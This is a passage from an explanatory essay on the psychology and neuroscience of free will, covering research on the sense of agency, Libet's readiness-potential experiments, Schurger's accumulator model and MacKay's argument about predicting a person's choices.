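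### Oneself and other people

People also think they are freer than others. In experiments published in 2010, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people thought their own pasts and futures were less predictable than those of their peers. They also believed that more paths were open to them than to their peers, including bad ones, and that their intentions and desires did more to guide what they would do.

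Nichols's argument predicts that people will think they are freer than others, because they expect to see the causes of their own decisions but not those of other people's. Failing to see any causes behind someone else's decision therefore tells them little. If people believed in freedom simply because they were ignorant of causes, one might expect them to think others were freer, since they know even less about what is going on in other people's minds.

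But there are simpler explanations. People can usually think of more things they might do next year than things a roommate might do, because they know more about their own plans and opportunities. They may also know the roommate mainly by her habits, which make anyone look predictable. And people's own choices may really be as hard to predict as they think.

The bias blind spot, people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others, looks like a similar effect. Pronin and Kugler explain it by introspection. Their participants said they relied more on introspection when judging whether they themselves were biased, and more on how people generally behave when judging others. If that explanation is right, people infer that they are unbiased because they find no bias when they introspect, much as Nichols describes them inferring that their decisions have no sufficient causes.

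Mandel and colleagues confirmed the blind spot but cast doubt on that explanation. In their first experiment, 653 people read descriptions of biases and rated how much they and the average participant showed each one. They rated themselves 4.20 out of 7 on average and others 4.73. But the descriptions attributed the biases to people in general, so anyone who believed them had good reason to rate the average participant highly, but no information about themselves in particular. As expected if people relied on the descriptions, ratings of others varied less than self-ratings, and 74% of participants rated others above the middle of the scale, compared with 50% for themselves. Across two experiments, the explanation based on the descriptions had more support than the one based on introspection.

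The blind spot is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people look inward, find no bias and conclude that they have none. The same criticism applies less readily to the finding about free will, because people were asked how many paths were open to them and to a roommate without first being told that most people's paths are closed.

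## When acting and feeling responsible for the act come apart

A spectator who takes the magician's card knows that she took it, though she may be wrong about why. People can also be wrong about whether they did something. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) cites a patient whose left hand groped for nearby objects, picked at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied. She never denied that the hand was hers, but she spoke of it as if it acted on its own. Neurologists call this alien hand syndrome.

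The patient lacked a sense of agency over that hand. A sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Other people have this feeling about things they did not do. These errors suggest that people do not simply observe themselves causing their actions. Psychologists have two main accounts of where the feeling comes from.

### Prediction and inference

According to the comparison account, the brain predicts what a movement will look and feel like as it sends commands to the muscles. It then compares the prediction with what the person sees and feels. If they match, the person feels that she made the movement, and the feeling weakens if they don't.

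*From action intentions to action effects* (Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, 2014) describes experiments in which people moved a joystick while watching a virtual hand on a screen. When the virtual hand moved at an angle to their own, people were more likely to think someone else was moving it. Delays between people's movements and what they saw had similar effects.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner's account relies on inference. Imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and getting the idea that a certain branch is about to move. It moves, and later the same thing happens again. You would probably start to feel that you were moving it. Wegner and Wheatley think people are in much the same position with their own arms and legs, and that they feel they willed an action when a thought about it meets three conditions:

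- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action. If the branch moved first, you would only be noticing it.
- Consistency: the thought fits the action. If you thought of the branch and a nearby chicken fell over, you would not feel responsible.
- Exclusivity: the thought has no visible rival as a cause. If you saw a lumberjack moving the branch, the feeling would disappear.

The third condition resembles Spinoza's explanation, since people feel they willed an action partly because they do not see what else caused it. In *Self is Magic*, Wegner suggests that people get a poor account of how their minds work, and that they get the impression of free will by trying to make sense of it. But in his theory, people must also think they have found a cause, namely their own thought. Someone who saw no cause at all for her arm's movements might feel as the patient did about her left hand.

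People can lose the feeling of agency when another possible cause seems to be present. Wegner and Valerie Fuller had students rest their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with a partner's fingers on top. The students had to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements and answer easy questions for her, such as whether Washington, DC is the capital. The partner worked for the experimenters and heard no questions. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, but they credited the partner with 37% of the influence on the answers.

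### The shared pointer

Wegner and Wheatley also tried to make people feel they had done something they had not done. Each of 51 students sat opposite a partner posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys. Every 30 seconds or so, music in their headphones was the cue to stop the cursor. They then rated each stop on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

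Each student also heard words, which they believed were a mild distraction. The partner instead heard secret instructions, which on four trials were to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop there. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Ratings were highest, at roughly 60, when students heard the name 1 or 5 seconds before the stop, and about 45 when they heard it much earlier or just afterwards. The forced stops averaged 52 overall, close to the 56 for stops that the partner left to the student. When students were free to stop anywhere, they landed no closer to toys they had just heard named, so Wegner and Wheatley think the students probably did not help steer the cursor to the swan.

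The data are limited because the partner could not always reach the right toy in time. This left only 27 to 40 usable ratings for each timing, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, also objects that ratings near the middle of the scale do not show that students felt they had caused the stops. But the free stops did not score much higher, so students apparently had trouble telling the two kinds of stop apart.

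The students may have had trouble because both people were pushing the same board. *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer, 2020) argues that students were probably misjudging how much their hand had contributed, rather than whether a thought had caused the movement. Many students also said afterwards that they had searched the screen for the toys they heard named. A student who was looking for the swan when the cursor stopped on it might reasonably say that she had partly intended the stop.

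Later experiments produced similar effects with other methods. In 2004 Wegner and colleagues had people look in a mirror while another person's arms, placed where their own would be, made gestures. People felt more control over the gestures if they heard an instruction for each one just beforehand, but Nahmias notes that their ratings still averaged below 3 out of 7. In *Ageing and agency* (2017), 14 younger adults rated their control over an experimenter's arm at 3.36 when the instructions matched its movements and 1.39 when they did not. The effect was weaker in older adults. A well-timed thought seems to increase the feeling of agency, but in these experiments it mostly raised the feeling from very weak to modest.

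Wegner's three conditions also may not be enough for a normal feeling of agency. Nahmias cites the neurologist Oliver Sacks's patient Christina, who lost her sense of her body's position and movement and learned to get around by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and had no other apparent cause competing with them, but she said she felt disembodied. The comparison account explains her case better, because she lacked some of the signals that the brain would normally compare with its predictions. Inference better explains the students who answered for their partner, since their fingers moved normally and only their beliefs about the partner were unusual. The brain probably uses both kinds of evidence.

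### Actions that are easy to select

Both accounts usually place the sense of agency after the action, when there is something to compare or explain. But the sense of agency also depends on how smoothly a person selects the action beforehand. Chambon and colleagues describe an experiment by Dorit Wenke and colleagues in which people pressed a left or right key to match an arrow. Just before the arrow appeared, the screen briefly showed another that they could not consciously see, pointing the same way or the opposite way. A coloured patch appeared after each key press, and people later rated how much control they had felt over each colour.

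People felt more control over colours that appeared after they pressed in the direction of an unseen arrow, although their actual control was no greater. People also respond faster when the unseen arrow agrees with the visible one, so perhaps they were judging their control by their speed. Chambon and Haggard tested this by changing the timing so that agreeing arrows slowed people down. People still felt more control after agreeing arrows, even though they were slower and made more mistakes.

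The effect does not always appear. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* (2020) found no significant difference in felt control among 38 people, some of whom had a movement disorder. If the effect is real, it fits Lau and colleagues' finding that easy decisions feel freer.

*You should read this!* (Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis, 2014) reports an experiment that bears more directly on Spinoza. People chose freely between a left and a right button, heard a tone, and rated how far they, rather than the computer, had caused the tone. Before each choice, the screen showed the word "left" or "right", either too briefly to see or for long enough to read. People felt more agency after following the word than after going against it when the word was invisible, but less when it was visible.

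The same influence can strengthen the feeling of agency when it is hidden and weaken it when it is visible, much as Spinoza would expect. But ignorance cannot fully explain this, because people were equally unaware of the hidden words they followed and the ones they went against, yet those words affected their ratings differently. A visible "left" may also have felt like an order. And people were rating whether they had caused a tone, which is weak evidence of whether they felt able to press the other button.

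### Does time shrink between an action and its effect?

Ratings of control depend on what people are willing to say and how they understand the question, so many researchers use a less direct measure. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when a key press causes a tone, people think the press happened later and the tone earlier than when either occurs alone. Haggard and colleagues called this apparent shortening of the interval intentional binding. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the finger move, the interval seemed longer instead.

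Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, tested whether having more options strengthens binding. Their participants watched a clock hand that went round every 2.5 seconds and pressed a button whenever they liked. In some blocks they could press only one button, and in others they could choose among three or seven. A tone followed 200 milliseconds later, and they reported where the clock hand had been at the press or the tone. The averages for the 23 people analysed give these shifts, in milliseconds:

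| Buttons available | Press seemed later by | Tone seemed earlier by | Total binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | −11 (it seemed later) | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| 7 | 47 | 20 | 67 |

Total binding rose with the number of buttons, but only the difference between one and seven was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. It would have narrowly missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test. Another problem is that the differences in the second column, for the press, come entirely from how people judged presses that produced no tone. When a tone followed, they judged the time of the press almost identically with one, three and seven buttons.

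Barlas and Obhi did not ask how free or in control people felt. Even if more options strengthen binding, they may not make a choice feel freer, and in the experiments by Lau and colleagues they generally didn't.

Researchers also disagree about whether binding depends on intention. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who only watched a virtual hand press it. Binding was equally strong in both cases, which suggests that it comes from seeing one event cause another. But in *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) could not reproduce this result. In their first experiment, with 26 people, the interval between the press and the tone seemed to last 271 milliseconds on average when people pressed the button themselves and 335 milliseconds when the virtual hand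 pressed it.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, reported that intervals seemed no shorter after people moved voluntarily than after something else moved them. Intervals seemed shorter after either kind of movement than after an outside event. The researchers attribute this to how the brain combines and predicts sensations.

Binding seems a poor substitute for asking people how much control they feel. In *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* (2023), 27 people rated their control at 5.07 on average when they acted freely and 3.78 when someone coerced them. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with their binding, though a study this small could have missed a moderate correlation. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls it a misinterpretation to say that binding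 measures an implicit sense of agency.

### Electrodes and divided brains

Surgeons sometimes stimulate an awake patient's brain, partly to find out which areas they must not damage. When the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield made patients' hands move this way, the patients told him that he had done it, not them. In 1991 Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported that stimulating another area, near the midline and towards the front of the brain, sometimes gave patients an urge to move. A stronger current there could produce an actual movement.

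Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) separated the feeling from the movement more completely by stimulating the brains of seven patients during surgery. In parts of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, a weak current made patients want to move a hand, a foot or their lips. With a stronger current, patients believed that they had moved, although recordings showed no muscle activity. Stimulating the premotor cortex, further forward, made patients' mouths or limbs move, but they firmly denied having moved. These results fit the comparison account fairly well if the parietal stimulation produced a prediction of movement without the movement.

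Penfield's patients knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brains, so they had an obvious explanation for their hand movements besides their own intentions. José Delgado described a patient who regarded movements caused by stimulation as his own. Stimulation made him turn his head and body as if he were looking for something. When Delgado asked what he was doing, he said that he was looking for his slippers, or that he had heard a noise. He may have been inventing reasons for a movement that the current had caused. But Delgado admitted that the current might instead have made the patient hear or imagine something, in which case he really was looking for it.

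The best-known case of this kind is P.S., a patient whom Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied in the 1970s. Surgeons had treated his epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of his brain. After this operation, a picture shown briefly on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, and one on the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand.

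Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had received only the image of the claw. When they asked him why he chose those pictures, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

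He explained the chicken correctly, but his explanation of the shovel was almost certainly false. Like the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected, he apparently found a reason that fitted what he could see. His speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it could hardly have been planning to choose a shovel to go with it, and the case therefore fits Wegner's priority condition poorly. Wegner and Wheatley accept such cases as exceptions, in which people claim an action afterwards because it makes sense as theirs.

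This could also explain why P.S. accepted what his left hand did, while patients with an alien hand do not. Damage to the same bundle of fibres can cause an alien hand. But P.S. was supposed to be choosing pictures, and his left hand chose one, whereas a hand that grabs its owner's throat does not fit anything she is trying to do. Still, we cannot tell from P.S.'s explanation how strongly he felt that he had made the choice, let alone whether he felt he could have pointed to something else.

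### Are people usually wrong?

Wegner concluded from evidence like this that conscious will is an illusion. Wegner and Wheatley argue that unconscious processes produce both the thought of an action and the action, and that people take the thought for the cause because it comes first. This is like thinking that a falling barometer causes storms, when low air pressure causes both. Wegner and Wheatley also appeal to experiments on the timing of intentions.

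Nahmias argues that errors in unusual conditions do not show that people's intentions fail to cause their actions the rest of the time. A person may sometimes feel that she caused something she did not cause, or move without feeling that she caused the movement. Vision can go wrong in similar ways. A hologram can make someone see an orange that is not there, and someone can fail to see a real orange. Yet when people see an orange, there usually is one, and it is usually what makes them see it.

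Showing that the feeling is generally wrong would require evidence that the brain processes behind conscious intentions do not influence those that produce actions. Nahmias thinks this is possible but highly unlikely. He adds that an experience can be incomplete without being an illusion. Someone who sees one billiard ball set another moving does not see the molecules involved, but is right that the first ball moved the second.

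Wegner and Wheatley partly concede the point. They say that the apparent and real causes of actions probably match some of the time, and that a feeling of will can indicate that the mind is causing an action. They also claim that the belief in conscious causation is an error, but their evidence supports the first, more modest claim much better.

There is also evidence that conscious plans affect behaviour. *Why Cognitive Sciences Do Not Prove That Free Will Is an Epiphenomenon* (2019) describes experiments by the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer. In one, women intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer within a month. All of those who had written down when and where they would do it did so, compared with 53% of the others. In another, people recovering from addiction had to write a résumé by the end of the day. Of those who had planned when and where to write it, 80% did so, compared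 with none of those who had planned their lunch instead.

A defender of Wegner could reply that planning also changes unconscious processes, and that these later caused the action. That may be true, but the people would still have been right that their planning made a difference.

### Causing a movement and having a choice

The sense of agency differs from the feeling that a decision was open. Someone who hands her wallet to a robber feels her arm move as she intended, but she may feel that she had no real choice. Someone lying still in bed can choose a name for her baby and feel quite free to pick another. The two feelings can still affect each other, as the lower ratings of control under coercion suggest.

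People can feel that they are the source of an action without willing each movement. Nahmias points out that after deciding to fetch a beer, a person walks to the fridge without forming a separate intention for every step. She feels that the whole trip was her doing because it came from her plan. Balaguer notes that people do many things every minute without deciding to do them, and he thinks life would be unbearable otherwise. For him, the question of free will is whether people are free in their conscious decisions, especially those in which they feel torn between options.

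Wegner's theory therefore helps most with a modest form of source freedom, in which people feel that their own thoughts cause their actions. It does not explain why they feel they could have done something else. The students with the shared pointer said how much they had intended each stop, but nobody asked them whether they could have stopped on a different toy.

A 1992 study by Joaquim Brasil-Neto and colleagues comes closer to testing how open a choice feels. The researchers magnetically stimulated the motor area on one side of the brain while people chose whether to move their left or right index finger. People tended to move the finger on the side opposite the stimulation, particularly when they responded quickly, but they still felt that they were choosing. Wegner and Wheatley note that the published report does not detail how the researchers assessed this feeling. If people did feel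 that they were choosing, the result resembles those from magicians' forces.

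## Brain recordings and the moment of decision

The best known of the timing experiments Wegner and Wheatley cited are by the American neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In 1965 the German researchers Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered that the electrical potential at the top of the scalp slowly becomes more negative for a second or more before people move of their own accord. Researchers call this build-up the readiness potential. A second seems a long time to prepare a small movement, and Libet wanted to know whether people are aware of wanting to move for that whole time.

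### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reported results from five students. Each student watched a spot of light circle a screen once every 2.56 seconds, like a fast second hand on a clock. After one full turn, she flexed the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. The experimenters asked her to let the urge appear by itself rather than plan the movement. She then reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move.

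Electrodes on her forearm showed when the muscle became active, and others on her scalp recorded the readiness potential, which is visible only when recordings from many movements (here, 40) are averaged. In separate runs, students reported when they had actually moved, or when they had felt a faint pulse on the hand. Students could not predict the pulse, but the experimenters knew when it came, so these reports showed how accurately students read the clock. On average, the reported time was about 50 milliseconds too early.

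| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, when students had planned some of the movements | 1,025 milliseconds |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series with no planning | 535 milliseconds |
| Student reports wanting to move | 204 milliseconds |
| Student reports moving | 86 milliseconds |

Even when students said they had planned none of the 40 movements, the readiness potential usually began about 350 milliseconds before they were aware of wanting to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins to initiate such movements unconsciously.

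Libet and colleagues left two roles for consciousness. A person might still veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, and students reported urges that they had suppressed. Libet and colleagues also said their evidence did not rule out that people consciously initiate an action when they deliberate first.

The timings are rough. Students reported moving before their muscles were active, which cannot be right if they were sensing the movement itself. They also dated their wish to move about 50 milliseconds earlier when they had already practised reporting the movement. In a few series without planning, the gap was either 87 or 334 milliseconds, depending on how one defines the start of the readiness potential. But these errors are mostly too small to reverse the order of events, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues broadly supports that order.

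*The performance of mind* (2026) raises a different objection. The students had consciously agreed to flex their wrists before any readiness potential began, so only their awareness of exactly when they would flex could have come late.

### Predicting left or right

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to predict from brain scans which of two buttons people would press. While being scanned, 12 people watched a stream of letters and pressed a left or right button when they felt the urge. They then identified the letter that was on the screen when they decided. On about nine trials in ten, they reported deciding within a second of the press. For each person, a computer program learned which patterns of brain activity preceded left and right presses in nine of ten scanning runs, then predicted the presses in the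 tenth.

Patterns of activity at the very front of the brain and in a region towards the back predicted the choice seven seconds before people reported deciding. Scanners measure changes in blood flow, which lag behind brain activity, so the activity may have come up to ten seconds before the reported decision. But these predictions were right at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

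An accuracy of 60% could mean that people leaned slightly towards one button on every trial. It could also mean that the early activity settled the choice on a fifth of trials and was unrelated to it on the rest, since 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. Neither possibility would show that people's choices are generally fixed ten seconds ahead.

The program might also have picked up on people's habits, because people who try to press buttons at random often fall into patterns. Soon and colleagues tried to prevent this by testing 36 volunteers beforehand and scanning only those who pressed the two buttons about equally often without being told to. The lengths of their runs of identical presses also looked random. In a press release from the German science news service idw, the researchers said they did not know where the final decision happens, or whether a person can still reverse a decision prepared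 in these regions.

Itzhak Fried had produced urges to move in earlier work by stimulating patients' brains. In 2011, he and his colleagues recorded single neurons as patients moved voluntarily. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that activity near the midline of the frontal lobes increased gradually, starting several hundred milliseconds before patients reported the urge to move. When patients chose which hand to use, the increase was larger in neurons on the side of the brain opposite that hand. The build-up seen in scalp recordings therefore also occurs in individual neurons, and some of it is related to which movement a person will make.

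### Waiting for a random fluctuation

Libet lined up his recordings at the moment of movement and examined the activity that came before it. In *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) argue that this method can make a decision seem to begin earlier than it did.

Suppose someone averages a river's level over the days before each flood and finds that it rises steadily for a week. This doesn't show that a flood was already certain when the rise began, because the river may have risen just as much at other times and then fallen again. The average excludes those rises because no flood followed them.

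Schurger and colleagues propose that something similar happens in Libet's task. A person who has agreed to move fairly soon keeps the activity in her motor system close to the level that triggers a movement. The activity fluctuates randomly, and she moves when a fluctuation carries it over that threshold. In their model, the activity *x* changes in each small time step by

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

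where

- *I* is a steady push towards moving, which comes from knowing that she is supposed to move before long
- *k* is a leak, which pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it is
- *ξ* is a random number drawn afresh at each step, and *c* sets the size of this noise
- Δ*t* is the length of a step, here a thousandth of a second

They used *I* = 0.11 and *k* = 0.5, so the push and the leak balance when *x* is 0.22. Without noise, *x* would never reach the threshold of 0.298. With *c* = 0.1, the noise typically moves *x* about 0.1 above or below 0.22, so *x* will eventually cross the threshold.

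If the noise stopped, these fluctuations would take two seconds to lose about 63% of their size. Activity that reaches the threshold was therefore probably already higher than usual a second earlier, so an average over many crossings shows a gradual rise even if nothing special happens when the rise begins.

Libet and colleagues had considered a similar idea in 1983, but objected that something would still have to start the process when the readiness potential begins. That objection doesn't apply to this model, in which the fluctuations go on all the time and seem to have a beginning only because of which stretches researchers choose to average. Schurger and colleagues think the same selection could explain the build-up in Fried's neurons.

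They tested the model by repeating Libet's task. They chose the model's values to fit how long people waited before moving, and the same values closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential in 14 people. They also played a click at unpredictable times and asked people to press the button as soon as they heard it. If the activity fluctuates constantly, people should respond fastest when it happens to be near the threshold already. In 13 people, the scalp potential before the click was more negative on the trials with the fastest responses than on those with the slowest. People probably weren't preparing for the click, because they couldn't predict when it would come.

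On this account, the decision to move *now* happens when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press. People in the experiment reported feeling the urge to move at about the same time, so their awareness may not have lagged behind the decision. Schurger and colleagues say their results show only that the readiness potential could reflect random fluctuations, not that it does.

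Even if they are right, there is still a cause that people don't know about. Someone reading a newspaper may reach for her coffee at one moment rather than half a second later because of a fluctuation she can't notice. If a friend asks why she reached for it just then, she will probably say, correctly, that she had no particular reason, though she knows why she wanted the coffee.

### Choosing a charity

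Libet asked his students to move for no reason. *Action fluency and conscious intention* describes a definition of voluntary action with several features, including that the person is conscious of acting, that nothing external immediately triggers the action, and that the action serves a goal or responds to reasons. It notes that most brain studies have concentrated on only one of these features. Libet's task captures the lack of an external trigger well, but it leaves out most of what people think about when they make an important decision.

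*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of decision in 18 people. On each trial, participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a left or right key. In some blocks of trials, their choice determined which charity would receive $1,000. In others, each charity would receive $500 whichever key they pressed.

| | Consequential choices | Arbitrary choices |
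|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 2.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings of the charities | 91% | 52% |
| People whose scalp potential clearly fell before the press | 5 of 18 | 14 of 18 |

The average readiness potential was clear before arbitrary choices but did not differ significantly from zero before consequential ones. Another signal, which reflects preparation to move one particular hand, was about equally strong before both kinds of choice. This suggests that the recordings were good enough to detect preparation for a consequential choice.

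People responded more slowly when making consequential choices, which might have hidden a readiness potential. Maoz and colleagues therefore also compared each person's fastest consequential choices, which took 1.6 seconds on average, with their slowest arbitrary ones, which took 1.4 seconds. The difference in readiness potential remained.

The readiness potential was much reduced before consequential choices, but its complete absence is less certain. In the main analysis, the data did not clearly favour absence over a weak potential. When the researchers measured the change from a baseline closer to the key press, they found moderate evidence that the potential was absent.

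Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations drive arbitrary choices, while consequential choices depend on a comparison of values in another part of the brain. In their model, support for each charity builds up until support for one reaches a threshold, and the preferred charity usually gets there first. An electrode at the top of the head would pick up little of this process.

If so, we can learn little from Libet's findings about how people choose a charity. But the lack of a readiness potential doesn't show that consciousness controls the choice. In the model, a donor need not be aware of the build-up of support, even if she could correctly say which charity she values more.

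### The dispute since 2025

In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) describe a continuing debate about the readiness potential between "early-decision" accounts, in which it reflects planning and preparation, and "late-decision" accounts like Schurger's.

In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) tested whether people are aware of the early build-up. They asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone. After the tone, students said whether they had already been preparing to move. An earlier study had found a build-up before the interruption when people said they had been preparing, which suggested that they were aware of it.

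In the new experiment, students sometimes pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone, presumably because it was too late to stop. Gavenas and colleagues analysed these trials separately and found a build-up before the tone. They found none on trials where students held still and said they had been preparing. When they combined the two kinds of trial, they saw the same pattern as in the earlier study. Participants in that study may simply have been about to move when the experimenters interrupted them.

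Only 20 of the students had a usable readiness potential, and they seldom said they were preparing, so the experiment could have missed a weak relationship. Their reports of preparing were, however, associated with a change in a brain rhythm over the motor area that controls the hand. Gavenas and colleagues think that people may sometimes be able to sense the fluctuating activity when a question prompts them to, but that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention.

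Schurger's model also has a rival that fits much of the same evidence. In the rival model, activity rises in a straight line towards a threshold, at a speed that varies randomly from trial to trial. That speed fixes when the person will move unless something intervenes. This matters for the question of early decisions because the noise in Schurger's model continues, so a rise two seconds before a movement could still die away.

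Other findings suggest that the readiness potential is more than noise. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that trial-to-trial variation in brain activity fell more before people chose to skip ahead in a task than before they skipped on instruction, which suggests a consistent process of preparation. Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025), in *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, had 36 people press buttons at their own pace and found that the potential reflected what they expected a press to produce. Both results are compatible with the brain preparing a movement and noise determining exactly when it happens.

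The line between arbitrary and reasoned action may not be sharp in the brain either. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (2025), 26 people worked on a planning puzzle in a scanner. When they had to find the moves themselves, they used some of the same frontal regions that researchers associate with simple voluntary movements. These results are about blood flow and Maoz's are about an electrical signal, so they don't contradict each other, but the overlap in regions makes it harder to assign the two kinds of choice to entirely separate systems.

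Some recent work still accepts the strong interpretation of Libet. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* (2026) says that the brains of Libet's participants were "already announcing the inevitability of a particular action" before they were conscious of willing it. The evidence doesn't support that claim. *Free will beyond confusion* (2026) points out that the process Libet measured does not always end in a movement, as Libet himself stressed. The late-decision account is not settled, but it is plausible enough that researchers can no longer assume the brain decides when the readiness potential starts.

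### Dating a choice too early

Libet's comparison also requires people to know roughly when they decided. Bear and Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, found that people can think they made a choice before an event that influenced it. In two studies, participants tried to choose one of several options in their heads before a computer highlighted one at random. They then reported what they had chosen.

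Suppose there are five options. If people have really finished choosing before the computer highlights one, the highlighted option should match their choice 20% of the time. Their preferences make no difference, because the computer picks without knowing them. Now suppose that people who say they had already chosen report a match 30% of the time. If the highlighting determined a share *s* of those choices and the rest matched only by chance, then

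*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.3

so *s* is 0.125, or one choice in eight.

Bear and Bloom found more matches than chance would produce when an option was highlighted soon after people thought they had chosen. If people simply liked to report a match, they should have done so after long delays too. Bear and Bloom conclude that the highlighted option sometimes influenced a choice people felt they had already made.

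A bias in reporting could produce part of this pattern. Someone leaning towards an option when it lights up may say she had already chosen it, but if a different one lights up, she may admit she was still undecided. The highlighting would then affect whether she counts her choice as already made, not which option she chose. Either way, people would be wrong about when or whether they had made up their minds.

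This casts doubt on precise reports of when a decision happened, but it doesn't remove Libet's gap. If people date their decisions too early, they become aware of them later than they report, and the gap is larger. An error of this kind also couldn't explain a prediction made seven seconds ahead.

It also shows an unusual way that people can be unaware of what influenced a choice. The stocking shoppers thought position was irrelevant to quality. Someone who mistakenly believes she had already chosen when an option lit up has an even better reason to deny that this influenced her, because a later event can't affect an earlier choice.

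### When people decide for reasons

Suppose a scanner could predict, five seconds in advance, that the shopper in the bookshop will buy the book. She might be thinking about its price during those five seconds. The scanner could then be detecting those thoughts, and she would be aware of the cause that made the prediction possible. So brain activity that precedes a decision need not be a hidden cause separate from the person's reasons.

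In a control experiment, Soon and colleagues told people when to choose between the two hands, so that the choice was conscious at a known time. The region at the front of the brain whose activity had predicted choices seconds ahead also carried information about the choice while people were consciously making it. Activity there therefore isn't enough to show that a decision was unconscious.

To show that people don't know their own reasons, researchers would need to compare brain recordings with what people can report. They could scan people choosing between apartments and ask afterwards how much size and traffic had mattered. If the recordings predicted the choices no better than the reports, the comparison would give no sign of a hidden influence. If the recordings predicted them better, researchers would still have to find out what they had picked up that the reports had missed. It might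 be a response to the smell of coffee in one of the apartments, or only a random fluctuation.

Random fluctuations probably matter most when the options are close in appeal. Schurger and colleagues suggest that a fluctuation could tip someone who is both hungry and thirsty towards a muffin or a coffee. The charity choices fit this idea. When people had rated one charity much higher than the other, they chose it 99% of the time, so fluctuations could rarely have changed the outcome. When the ratings were closer, people chose the higher-rated charity 83% of the time. Fluctuations could have decided some of the other 17% of choices, though some may reflect changes of mind or imprecise ratings.

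Ignorance of such fluctuations probably doesn't explain why some choices feel freer than others. Fluctuations can influence easy choices the least, yet Lau and colleagues found that easy choices feel freer. Older causes, such as whatever first made a donor care about one charity, would not show up in a recording of the last ten seconds before her choice.

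## Mathematical arguments that a decider cannot foresee its own decision

Even someone who knew every cause of a decision she was about to make, down to the state of each neuron, wouldn't know what she was going to choose until she had worked out what those causes lead to. Some scientists and philosophers think a choice feels open because the person deciding doesn't yet know the result, so it would feel open even if every step of the process were deterministic.

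The physicist Seth Lloyd writes in an appendix to *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) that he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe for lunch for years. He would study the menu for a long time and always order the half plate of chile rellenos. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, although his wife knew all along what he would order.

### Porridge or prunes

The British physicist Donald MacKay is best known for a version of this argument that he published in the journal *Mind* in 1960. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay asks whether an observer who knows everything about someone's brain and can calculate without limit could give her an infallible prediction of whether she will have porridge or prunes for breakfast.

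MacKay argues that an observer cannot reliably predict a person's choice if she reads the prediction before choosing. The observer bases the prediction on her brain as it was before she read it, and reading it changes her brain. If he tries to allow for this change, he must also allow for the effect of the revised prediction, and so on without end. If her brain is deterministic, he could still correctly predict what she will choose for breakfast, as long as he doesn't tell her. She can't defy a prediction of a sneeze that is already well under way, because reading it doesn't enable her to stop the sneeze. MacKay concludes that the freedom people feel is their power to defy anyone who tells them what they will choose. He credits the basic logical point to the philosopher Karl Popper.

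But whether the observer can succeed depends on how she reacts to predictions. Here are three imaginary diners:

| Diner | If told "porridge" | If told "prunes" | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Eats prunes | Eats porridge | Neither |
| Suggestible | Eats porridge | Eats prunes | Either |
| Devoted to porridge | Eats porridge | Eats porridge | "Porridge" |

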